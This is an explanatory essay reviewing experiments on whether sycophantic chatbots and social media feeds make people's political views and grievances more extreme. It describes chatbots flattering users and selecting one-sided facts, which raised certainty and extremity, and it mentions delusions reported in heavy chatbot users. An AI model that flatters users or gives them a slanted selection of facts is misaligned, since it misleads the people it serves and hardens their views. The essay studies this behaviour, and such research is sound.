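Clinicians have described an extreme form of private certainty in people who develop delusions during intensive chatbot use. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the user's beliefs and the chatbot's replies amplify each other. The evidence so far consists of media reports, case reports and early observational data, and nobody has established that chatbots cause the delusions. The reported cases share three main themes: a spiritual awakening, a conscious or godlike AI, and a romance with the chatbot. People who never met ended up with similar beliefs, perhaps because they were talking to similar models. Private conversations can therefore produce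 convictions that many people share, but these people don't seem to have formed a group with a common enemy.

### How camps could form

Political opinions differ from most private grievances because the camps already exist. If chatbots strengthened whatever view each user brought, Larks and Owls would move further apart on rents without meeting, even if they all used the same chatbot. The experiments on political views test whether that happens. For private grievances to divide people into camps, something would first have to align them.

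People might choose chatbots by party. All the Larks would then get similar arguments and hear the same people blamed, and the choice of chatbot could become a sign of membership. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the American think tank Brookings, reports the results of two political quizzes given to seven chatbots around autumn 2025. Arya, from the conservative social media company Gab, scored in the most right-wing category of one quiz and was the most conservative of the seven on the other. It rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70. Nearly all the other chatbots gave both parties 50 or declined to answer.

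The other attempts at a conservative chatbot were less successful. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but scored on the left in both quizzes. Elon Musk's Grok had moved to the right on one quiz, but the other classed it as an "establishment liberal". Even Arya gave varying answers to more than 40% of the questions when the researchers repeated them. These models are now old, and a quiz is a poor substitute for a conversation, but the results show that chatbots with a partisan brand don't always give partisan replies.

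Brookings cites research in which people tended to prefer models that shared their beliefs, but it has no figures on which voters use which chatbot. Sycophancy may even slow a partisan split among users, because someone whose ordinary chatbot already agrees with them has little reason to look for a partisan one. A company that made its chatbot challenge users more often could lose some of them to a rival whose chatbot never does. That would be a drawback of reducing sycophancy, but perhaps a small one, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that users cared more about quality than flattery.

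Camps could also grow out of grievances that people already share. Suppose Maya's complaint is about her landlord, a company with four thousand other tenants, and chatbots tell hundreds of them that the latest rent increase is unfair. At first their grievances are separate, like those of the women in Chicago before they saw the television program about the strip search. Then somebody starts a group chat. The tenants join it already sure of themselves, with arguments prepared, and learn that the others are angry too. Ordinary group polarization can then make their views more extreme. Their earlier conversations with chatbots may strengthen this effect, since people who sound confident are more persuasive, or weaken it, since people who have already thought hard about an issue tend to shift less. If the rent increase really is unfair, the tenants may be better off for having found each other.

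## Whether chatbots make political views more extreme

Unlike the tenants, who need a group chat to become a camp, the Larks and the Owls are already opposing parties. If chatbots tell every Lark that the rent cap is a good idea and every Owl that it is a bad one, the parties could move apart without their members coordinating. Two large experiments offer evidence on whether this happens, but their results seem to conflict. Flattering chatbots made people's political views more extreme in one experiment, while a chatbot that mostly took people's side brought their choices closer together in the other.

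### Flattering chatbots and gun control

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. The chatbot was instructed to validate the views of one group and question those of another, and it had no special instructions for a third. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

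Talking to the validating chatbot made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher, according to Iyer. On a scale of support from 0 to 100, that shift would take a Lark from 80 to nearly 83 and an Owl from 20 to just over 17, widening the gap between them from 60 points to about 65. The change is small, but it comes from one short chat. Ten chats probably wouldn't have ten times the effect, because the later ones would mostly repeat earlier arguments.

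The disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. It made people's views 2.28 points less extreme than the control group's and lowered their certainty. Conlon and Schwardmann summarize the study more cautiously in their own paper, writing that flattering and challenging models "sometimes shift reported attitudes".

Without special instructions, GPT-4o did not significantly increase how extreme people's views were, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Iyer takes this to mean that the ordinary model was not sycophantic. Its responses may instead have slightly favored people's existing views while also raising points they hadn't considered, so that the two effects roughly cancelled out. To find out, someone would have to count the arguments on each side in the conversations.

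The third experiment, with 1,183 people and chatbots running on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, tested whether flattery makes views more extreme by telling people they are right or by giving them facts that support their view. Some chatbots validated people's views and others disagreed, and some of each kind gave facts while the rest gave none. People with a validating chatbot ended up with more extreme views than those with a disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots gave facts.

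So telling a Lark that she has sound instincts may barely change her view of rents, but showing her five studies in favor of the cap and none against could shift it. We would expect this if one-sided arguments drive group polarization. Praise instead made the conversation more enjoyable. A company could therefore keep its chatbot friendly and still reduce its effect on people's politics by having it present a fairer selection of facts.

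Users may not notice when a chatbot's selection of facts is unfair. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In Cheng's conversations about quarrels, by contrast, similar numbers of people called the affirming and critical chatbots objective. Perhaps people are quicker to suspect bias when the subject is politics. A committed Lark may think that a list of facts that all favor the rent cap is a fair summary, and that a balanced list is biased toward the Owls.

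The flattering chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This might make them think less of their political opponents, but having a higher opinion of themselves is not the same as disliking opponents.

### A chatbot that brought choices together

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 US adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. Some decisions had a right answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on people's values, such as how much of a competition winner's prize to give to the loser, or how strongly to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Most of the decisions involved real money.

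In one of them, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount they sent would double, but there was a 10% chance that the stranger would get nothing. Participants first said whether they were leaning towards sending a substantial amount or little to nothing. For each decision, chance determined whether they decided straight away or first talked for about three minutes to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or a version with an extra instruction to help them feel confident about their leaning. The decisions made straight away were the no-chat control that Cheng's experiments lacked.

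To measure polarization, the researchers compared people who had started out leaning in opposite directions:

gap = average choice of those who leaned up − average choice of those who leaned down

"Up" means towards the higher number, such as sending more money. Without a chat, the gap between people who leaned up and people who leaned down was about 1.03 standard deviations. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, those who had leaned up chose 0.11 standard deviations lower and those who had leaned down chose 0.10 higher. This narrowed the gap by about 0.22, or roughly a fifth.

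The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, even though 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised were on the user's side. The only widening that came close to statistical significance was in how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

The experiment found that the chatbot brought people's choices in these tasks closer together, but that sycophancy weakened this effect. Only six of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields predicted both results, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people apart. Senior researchers were no more accurate than junior ones.

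The more sycophantic version raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%. The gap was then only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chat, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra flattery therefore removed most of the narrowing, but it didn't leave people further apart than if they had never talked to a chatbot.

The 0.22 figure is probably somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, such as paying to vote or not. Someone who leans towards voting, and would have voted without the chatbot, can only switch to not voting, so even a chatbot that made answers more random would narrow the gap. When the researchers replaced these three choices with people's certainty about which option was right, the overall narrowing fell to 0.13 standard deviations.

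### Why the information outweighed the flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot flattered people but also gave them useful information, which influenced them more than the flattery did. Someone who leans towards keeping the $3 has probably already thought of the reasons for keeping it, so one good reason to share it may count for more than several familiar reasons to keep it. People may also discount a chatbot's enthusiasm, as they do an advertisement's, or may listen more willingly to an objection that comes with a compliment.

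Several results support this explanation. On tasks with a right answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the ordinary chat, which wouldn't happen if the chatbot had merely confused them. The narrowing also appeared larger among people who had at first misunderstood the task and so had more to learn, though this difference could be due to chance. The share of arguments on the user's side predicted the effect on choices better than the amount of agreement or flattery did. Rathje and colleagues similarly found that one-sided facts mattered more than validation.

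The researchers tested other explanations. If people had noticed the flattery and reacted against it, the more flattering version would have narrowed the gap further, but it did the opposite. The effect was also no larger in tasks people spent longer on, as it should have been if they had just needed more time to think.

It is less clear how far the result applies to politics. The gap narrowed about as much on moral and subjective decisions as on the others, which is some reason to expect the same of political opinions. But another task was deciding how to divide training time between two horses, which few people have strong feelings about. Their answers wouldn't disappoint their friends, and there was no hostile group on the other side. The researchers accept that flattery may have stronger effects on matters tied to people's identity or ego.

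Participants also wrote only about 80 words per conversation on average, and the chatbot knew nothing about their lives. Longer use could have different effects, since most of the models in Jain's study became more agreeable once they had a record of the user's conversations. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less often. Frequent users may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that frequent use protects people, but it is evidence against the idea that heavy users are the easiest to push apart.

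### Simulated voters in the Financial Times

In a Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (28 March 2026), Burn-Murdoch tested how the most widely used chatbots shape conversations about policy and society. The test had no human participants. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans.

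Burn-Murdoch concluded that all the chatbots nudge people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled conversations towards the center-right, and OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them towards the center-left. Hardliners on both sides moved towards the center even when the chatbot knew their politics.

In UnHerd (2026), the organizational scientist James Rosen-Birch explains where these movements came from. The users were language models, and the survey data determined what some of them were supposed to believe. After each simulated user had talked to a chatbot, Burn-Murdoch combined their views:

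new view = 0.8 × user's starting view + 0.2 × chatbot's stated view

This formula makes convergence almost inevitable. Suppose a Lark starts at +4 on the rent cap and an Owl at −4. A sycophantic chatbot takes a position of +3 with the Lark and −3 with the Owl. The formula then moves their views closer together, to +3.8 and −3.8, even though the chatbot took each person's side. The formula can show a user becoming more extreme only if the chatbot's position is even more extreme than the user's. But a real Lark who hears several new arguments for the cap may move from +4 to +5 even if the chatbot never states a position beyond +3.

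The 20% weight is questionable too. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study in *Science*, but Rosen-Birch objects that the models in that study were told to persuade people, and that its results don't support a universal shift of 20%. It is also unclear whether one language model changing its answer in response to another resembles a person changing their mind. Rosen-Birch also complains that the analysis ignored sycophancy. This seems unfair, since Burn-Murdoch reports that the result held after allowing for it, although the formula limits how much difference that allowance could have made.

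From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) also questions the scale. The blogger learned from discussing the data with Burn-Murdoch that the scale exaggerated the differences between Democratic and Republican voters, and that its far-left position was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, chatbots that nudge people away from the "fringe" left are moving them away from the views of a two-term president. The blogger adds that the chatbots left the overall spread of opinion largely unchanged, and that some fringe opinions may turn out to be right.

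The analysis is better evidence of what chatbots say than of how people respond. Burn-Murdoch found that chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism, while people who post on social media are more likely than the general population to believe them. So a user who expresses such a belief to a chatbot will usually meet some resistance, even if the chatbot is sycophantic about other things.

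### Chatbots that argue back

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel ran two experiments with 1,035 US adults. They tested two versions of a chatbot that argued against participants' most polarized views on topics such as gun regulation or American aid to Ukraine. One version was firm and direct, while the other acknowledged the person's points, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group had a pleasant conversation about a nonpolitical topic.

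People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than the control group. When the chatbot also listened to them, they felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, were more aware that they might be wrong, and were more willing to talk to opponents. The participants knew all along that they were talking to an AI.

These results suggest that a chatbot's arguments mainly affect people's positions, while its manner affects how they feel about the other side. If so, a chatbot that disagrees rudely could make a Lark more moderate on rents without making her like Owls any better. A warm chatbot that also gave her the Owls' best arguments could make her more moderate and help her like Owls more.

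In a related approach called *synthetic contact*, a chatbot plays a typical supporter of the other party. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,069 Democrats and Republicans chatted for five minutes with either such a chatbot or one that debated whether cats or dogs are better. The first group was instructed to learn how the other side thinks about immigration, and came away with less animosity towards that side. People who ask a chatbot about immigration at home are often looking for support rather than trying to understand an opponent.

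In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's party and its opinion independently. Their 1,983 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, each chose an issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position. They then exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that claimed to support one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. The team expected conversations to reduce polarization most when they were surprising, such as when a chatbot supporting the other party agreed with the participant or one supporting their own party disagreed.

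Affective polarization fell most among people whose chatbot belonged to the opposing party and agreed with them. They scored 5.3 points lower than people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them, on a measure that had averaged 47.5 before the chats. They also felt that the other party was closer to them on the issue. Affirmation can therefore reduce hostility if it seems to come from the other party. Ordinary chatbots don't usually claim to belong to a party, so their agreement may not have this effect.

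Allies who disagreed also lowered affective polarization, by 3.1 points, but mainly because people felt colder towards their own party. Under the usual measure, this counts as depolarization, as does feeling warmer towards the other party. Someone who hopes for more goodwill in politics would probably prefer the warmer feelings.

None of these conversations changed how extreme people's own views were, and the improvements were short-lived. At least a month later, the groups no longer differed, except that people who had met a disagreeing ally still saw a larger distance between themselves and their own party. The people who had the surprising conversations also found them less satisfying, which is a problem for anyone who hopes users will seek them out.

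### Arguing for your own side

Teachers sometimes ask students to argue against their own opinion to keep them from becoming entrenched. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues expected the same exercise to work with a chatbot (*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, 2026). They had 469 Americans argue with one about topics such as voting by mail. Some defended their real view, and others argued against it. Another 58 people wrote essays by themselves.

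Arguing for one's own side reduced polarization more than arguing for the other side, by about 0.2 standard deviations both for people's positions and for the difference in how they felt about people who agreed and disagreed with them. One likely reason is that the chatbot always took the opposite side. A supporter of postal voting who defended it heard the case against it, while a supporter who attacked it heard the chatbot defend what they already believed.

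In Brauer's discussion experiment, stating a view made students slightly more extreme. Zhu's participants also argued for their own view, but they got counterarguments and became more moderate. Explaining a grievance or an opinion to a chatbot may do little harm if the chatbot answers with something other than a better-written version of the same case.

The comparison with essay writers is less conclusive because there were so few of them. People who defended their own view against the chatbot shifted their position more than people who defended it in an essay, but the difference in feelings towards the other side was borderline significant. For devil's advocates, the chatbot had no advantage over an essay on either measure. They became slightly better at taking other people's perspectives over the following two weeks, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

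However, support for democratic norms fell among people who defended their own view against the chatbot, relative to people who did so in an essay. A conversation that makes someone more moderate on an issue can evidently make their other political attitudes worse.

### More flattery, or any chatbot at all

These experiments seem to conflict partly because they make different comparisons. Some compare a more sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one, while others compare talking to a chatbot with not talking to one.

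| Study | Comparison | Effect on people's positions |
|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic chatbot against ordinary chatbot | Gap 0.18 SD wider |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot against no chat | Gap 0.22 SD narrower |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic chatbot against no chat | No significant change |
| Rathje and colleagues | Validating chatbot against a chat about pets | More extreme |
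| Rathje and colleagues | Chatbot without special instructions against a chat about pets | No significant change |
| Hruschka and Appel | Disagreeing chatbot against a non-political chat | Less extreme |

Both main studies suggest that extra flattery makes chatbots more polarizing. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, it undid most of the convergence in views that the ordinary chatbot produced. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, a validating chatbot made views more extreme, while one without special instructions had no significant effect.

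They differ on how using a chatbot compares with not using one. A simple way to think about it is to add up two effects:

effect of using a chatbot = effect of new information + effect of flattery

If new information brings people together and flattery pushes them apart, the net effect depends on which is stronger. Most Americans have heard the arguments about guns and abortion for years, so a chatbot can tell them little new. They probably know less about how to save water for an uncertain growing season, which was one of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks. The older experiments on evenly split groups fit this explanation, since participants converged least on familiar questions.

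This explanation is plausible but untested. The two teams also gave their chatbots different instructions, and one measured opinions while the other mostly measured choices involving money. To test the explanation, a study could use only political questions, some familiar and some obscure, and compare an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one and no chat. If the explanation is right, the ordinary chatbot should bring Larks and Owls closer together on a little-known planning rule but barely change their views on abortion.

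The right comparison depends on the question. A company choosing how agreeable to make its next model should compare more flattery with less, and the evidence gives it a reason to choose less. Someone who wants to know whether chatbots have made a country more divided has to compare chatbot use with what people would have done otherwise. A mildly sycophantic chatbot might make a Lark more moderate if it replaces a party newsletter, but more extreme if it replaces a conversation with an Owl at work.

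Cheng's experiments on quarrels compared an affirming chatbot with a critical one, so they tested the effect of different degrees of affirmation. They don't contradict the finding that an ordinary chatbot can make people's choices more alike. But this may not happen in quarrels, where a chatbot has less new information to offer.

The evidence on certainty is more consistent. The validating chatbots made people more certain of their political views, and Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot made people more certain of their choices even though it also made those choices more alike. On tasks with a right answer, some of the added certainty was justified, because people also made smaller errors. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further but seemed to improve accuracy less. Chatbots might therefore bring the Larks and Owls slightly closer on rents while making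 both parties more certain that they are right.

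## Echo chambers and recommendation feeds as a guide

Most experiments on chatbots and political views involve one short conversation. Years earlier, people had a similar worry about social media, that software showing users what they like might drive them apart. Researchers have since tested this on tens of thousands of users, sometimes for months. Their results are a useful guide to chatbots if we account for how the two technologies differ.

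### Bubbles and echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles, filter bubbles and echo chambers, which people often treat as synonyms. An epistemic bubble is a set of sources that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics may hear about every new opera but miss their country's slide into fascism. A filter bubble is an epistemic bubble that technology creates, for example when a search engine personalizes its results. An echo chamber is a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, because their shared beliefs include reasons to distrust outsiders. Nguyen's main example is the audience of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who constantly attacked the mainstream media and the integrity of people who disagreed with him.

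An epistemic bubble can end as soon as people hear the views they were missing. But people in an echo chamber already expect outsiders to mislead them, so hearing from one may only strengthen their beliefs.

After one flattering chat about the pans, Maya is in something like an epistemic bubble. The chatbot left out Jonas's side because it had only Maya's, but it gave her no reason to disbelieve him. If he shows her the wet sheets, she can still change her mind. A reply such as "your sister always minimizes your feelings" would be more serious, because it would discredit the sister's advice before she gave it. Even then, Maya and the chatbot would not be an echo chamber, because Nguyen's definition requires a community, and one user and a chatbot are not one.

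Nguyen has also described "personal" echo chambers, which people can build with good intentions in fields where nobody can test who is an expert. Morality may be one of these fields. Maya can check a chatbot's arithmetic, but she can't check its judgment of quarrels in the same way. If she prefers the adviser whose verdicts seem most sensible to her, she may end up choosing the one that agrees with her.

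This affects how much confidence Maya should take from the chatbot's agreement. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of someone who reads several copies of the same newspaper and becomes surer of the headline with each one. Asking the same chatbot again is a bit like buying another copy. Asking three different chatbots is not much better if they all tend to side with the user, because Maya could have predicted that they would agree with her. She would learn more by describing the evening as Jonas would and seeing whether the verdict changed.

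### How a feed chooses posts

A social media feed can show the newest posts from the accounts someone follows. Most large platforms instead rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that the user will react. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes the ranking algorithm that Twitter, now called X, used in April 2023. For each post, the algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or lingering for at least two minutes.

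The system then has to turn its predictions into a single score. Suppose that a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10, and that a Lark who supports the rent cap opens the app. With invented chances, her feed might rank three posts like this:

| Post | Chance she likes it | Chance she replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Owl calls tenants freeloaders | 1% | 6% | 0.61 |
| A friend's new dog | 20% | 1% | 0.30 |
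| A calm explanation of the rent cap | 8% | 1% | 0.18 |

The Owl's insult comes first because she is likely to argue with it. The formula gives a furious reply as much weight as a friendly one. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has a different incentive, since a furious user will probably press thumbs-down.

In February 2023, Milli's team compared the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 users with the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's posts expressed more hostility between political camps (by 0.24 standard deviations) and left users feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17). Yet users said they wanted the algorithm's political posts less than the political posts among the newest ten.

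The researchers then reordered the same posts by what readers said they wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell, but almost entirely because there were fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Each reader had only about twenty posts to choose from, so a larger selection might have included more posts from the other side that readers wanted to see. Still, this feed is probably a closer match for a flattering chatbot than the real feed was, because it was pleasant to read and left out most of the people who disagreed.

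### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook

During the 2020 US election, Meta let academic researchers change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's own researchers took part but could not block the results. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved some users from the ranked feed to a newest-first feed for three months. The experiment covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

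People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts, more posts from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, fewer uncivil posts. Neither issue polarization nor affective polarization changed significantly. In a companion experiment, Guess's team removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. That didn't change polarization either, though people knew less about the news afterward.

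These changes altered many things at once. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea of a bubble more directly. It first measured how much of what American adults saw on Facebook came from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. For the typical user, about half came from these like-minded sources, 15% from the opposing side, and the rest from sources in between. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, which is nearly 48 million of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users.

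For three months, the researchers then reduced like-minded posts from 54% to 36% of what some of the 23,377 participants saw. Posts from the opposing side rose from 21% to 28%, but most of the replacement posts came from sources in between. The researchers found no detectable change in any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization and how extreme people's views were. They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

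The result is a reason not to treat what people see as a measure of what they come to believe. Even a careful survey of chatbot replies has this weakness, because it measures what chatbots say and not how it affects users. Chatbots could affirm users twice as often as other people do without making them any surer of themselves.

A less reassuring explanation is that the experiment changed little of what participants saw. Political posts made up about 7% of what the typical Facebook user saw. At the control group's average of 267 posts a day, that is about 18 political posts, of which perhaps ten come from like-minded sources. Cutting those by a third removes three or four a day. Participants could still watch television and talk to their friends, and when they saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than before to react to it.

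The experiment also only reduced like-minded posts. Nyhan's team chose this partly for ethical reasons, and pointed out that adding such posts might polarize people more than removing them depolarizes them. The worry about chatbots is that they add agreement, which the experiment did not test.

### More and less hostility on X

Other researchers changed how hostile the posts people saw were instead of whose side they came from. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded, so the researchers didn't need the company's permission. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

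A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of them. In the summer of 2024, during another presidential campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the experiment. After three days with an unchanged feed, one group spent a week seeing about 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, while another saw 23% more than its own.

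People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi's team compares these effects to about three years of ordinary change in the United States. Ordinary change is slow, so the effects are smaller than this comparison makes them sound. If the Larks in the imaginary town rated the Owls at 40, the calmer feed would raise that to about 42. Both estimates are imprecise. The true effect of the calmer feed could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 4 degrees.

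Modestly increasing hostility had about as large an effect as removing nearly all of it. This fits Nyhan's suspicion that adding and removing posts do not have equal and opposite effects, though the estimates are too rough to be sure. The hostile posts the researchers added also agreed with the reader's politics. A Lark would have seen more posts by angry Larks about Owls, and a chatbot could easily write such posts if she complained to it about Owls.

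Comparing this result with Nyhan's suggests that hostility towards opponents may do more to polarize feelings than agreement does. The comparison is imperfect, partly because the participants on X had a fair amount of politics in their feeds. About a third of the posts they saw were political, far more than on Facebook. Nyhan's treatment also reduced uncivil posts, but only from 3.2% to 2.8% of what people saw. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a commentary on the X experiment by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker: "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

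If the concern is hostility, a reply that disparages Jonas may do more harm than one that only endorses what Maya did. Researchers could test this by giving people one of the two replies and then asking how warmly they felt towards the other person.

### Six months on three platforms

Piccardi's team measured feelings the day after the experiment ended, so the effect might have faded within a week. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test. For up to six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension gave 9,386 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on a computer either their normal feed or one of five alternatives. One alternative ranked compassionate or well-reasoned posts higher and insulting ones lower. Another added news from a politically mixed set of reliable outlets.

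Across all five, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points, roughly as much as it ordinarily changes in two and a half years. People felt warmer towards the other party but cooler towards their own. On the team's broader index of affective polarization, the effect was only 0.027 standard deviations. An effect that small could easily be consistent with Nyhan's result on Facebook.

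The two alternatives described above had the clearest effects. Promoting constructive posts without lowering insulting ones did not significantly reduce polarization. This again suggests that hostility matters, but the difference between this version and the one that also lowered insulting posts could be due to chance. None of the changes had a detectable effect on support for political violence or on empathy for the other side.

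The effect after months was no larger than the one Piccardi's team found after a week. The two teams changed different things and used different measures, but the comparison does not support the idea that a small weekly effect keeps adding up. This is another reason not to estimate a year's effect by multiplying the effect of one chatbot conversation by the number of conversations.

### Switching an algorithm on is different from switching it off

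*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the algorithm that X itself uses, which neither of the other two experiments on X did. The study involved 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between a ranked feed and a newest-first feed. The researchers paid each participant to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks.

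Switching from the newest-first feed to the ranked feed moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For instance, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the newest-first feed changed none of these views. Affective polarization did not change significantly in either group.

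The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed them posts from conservative activists, some users followed those accounts, and the accounts' posts then appeared even in a newest-first feed. People who switched the algorithm off had often followed such accounts long before the experiment, and switching it off left those follows in place. This may explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect when they switched the algorithm off for Facebook and Instagram users.

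The explanation is uncertain because only about a quarter of the participants had been using the newest-first feed, and they had chosen it. They may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much they liked to control what they read.

| Study | Change | Length | Participants | Feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest-first feed on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | About 44,000 | No significant change |
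| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources on Facebook | 3 months | 23,377 | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts on X | 1 week | 727 | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts on X | 1 week | 529 | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on three platforms | Up to 6 months | 9,386 | Gap between the parties 1.5 points smaller |
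| Gauthier and colleagues | X's own algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | 4,965 | No significant change |

The same problem could arise with chatbots. Suppose that after a year of taking her quarrels to a chatbot, Maya has stopped calling her sister. An experiment that took the chatbot away for a month might find no improvement, because the sisters wouldn't automatically start talking again. Researchers could wrongly conclude that the chatbot had never made a difference. It would be better to follow people from when they first start asking a chatbot for advice, but people who haven't already started are getting harder to find.

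Gauthier's results also show that a technology can change a society's opinions without making its camps dislike each other more. X's algorithm pushed people in one direction, whereas a sycophantic chatbot would push Larks and Owls in opposite directions.

### When everybody's feed changes

Even the largest of these experiments changed the feeds of only tens of thousands of people, on platforms with many millions of users. Everyone else, including the people who wrote the posts, carried on as before. A politician who posts insults loses only one reader when a single user is shown fewer of them, and so has no reason to stop. But if the platform shows everyone fewer insults, the politician may find that calmer posts reach more people.

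Milli and colleagues object that the Facebook and Instagram experiments could not detect whether ranking by engagement had already changed what people chose to write. Stray and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own experiment. They expect that changing the ranking for all users would reduce polarization more than their experiment did, partly because less polarized people share less polarizing posts. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it at the scale of a whole platform, and people might look for insulting content elsewhere.

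For chatbots, the equivalent of the politician is the other person in the quarrel. An experiment that gives an affirming chatbot to Maya but not to Jonas provides little evidence about what happens in a flat where they both have one.

### Polarization that began before the internet

A technology can polarize people in an experiment without being responsible for much of the polarization in a country. In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (2017), Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro tested whether the internet was the main cause by checking whether polarization had grown fastest among the people who used it most.

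Boxell and his colleagues combined eight measures of polarization into an index and compared age groups in the United States. Polarization grew more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, on the index and on seven of the eight measures. Brown University (2017) reported that between 1996 and 2016 it grew more in the groups least likely to use the internet than in those most likely to. Boxell told The Brown Daily Herald (2017) that the index had been rising since 1972, when hardly anyone outside a few laboratories had a network connection.

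The comparison has a weakness, because young people's internet use could have polarized their grandparents indirectly. For example, politicians might have taken more extreme positions to please an online audience, and older people might then have seen those politicians on television. The three economists accept this in a research brief for the Cato Institute, but argue that the internet could be the main cause only if such indirect effects were very large compared with the direct ones. Shapiro suggested rising inequality as one possible alternative.

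The same economists also compared 12 OECD countries over four decades in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024). Affective polarization grew most in the United States, grew more slowly in five other countries, and fell in six. The internet and social media spread in all 12, so they can't explain the different trends on their own. They could still matter in combination with something else, such as a two-party system or partisan television news.

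These results are a reason to be cautious about blaming chatbots for the next rise in polarization. American affective polarization has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, according to Stray and colleagues, so a further 3-point rise in the five years after ChatGPT's release would only continue the existing trend. Similar comparisons between heavy and light users of AI could help test whether it has an effect, provided that researchers also allow for indirect effects.

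### Where chatbots differ from feeds

A feed can show only what somebody has already posted, and no one on Facebook has written a defence of Maya putting greasy pans on Jonas's bed. A chatbot can write one in seconds that cites her late shift and the three previous offences. An argument tailored to her case may persuade her more than a general post about lazy flatmates. Tailoring could also help correct her when she is wrong, since a chatbot can answer her particular objections.

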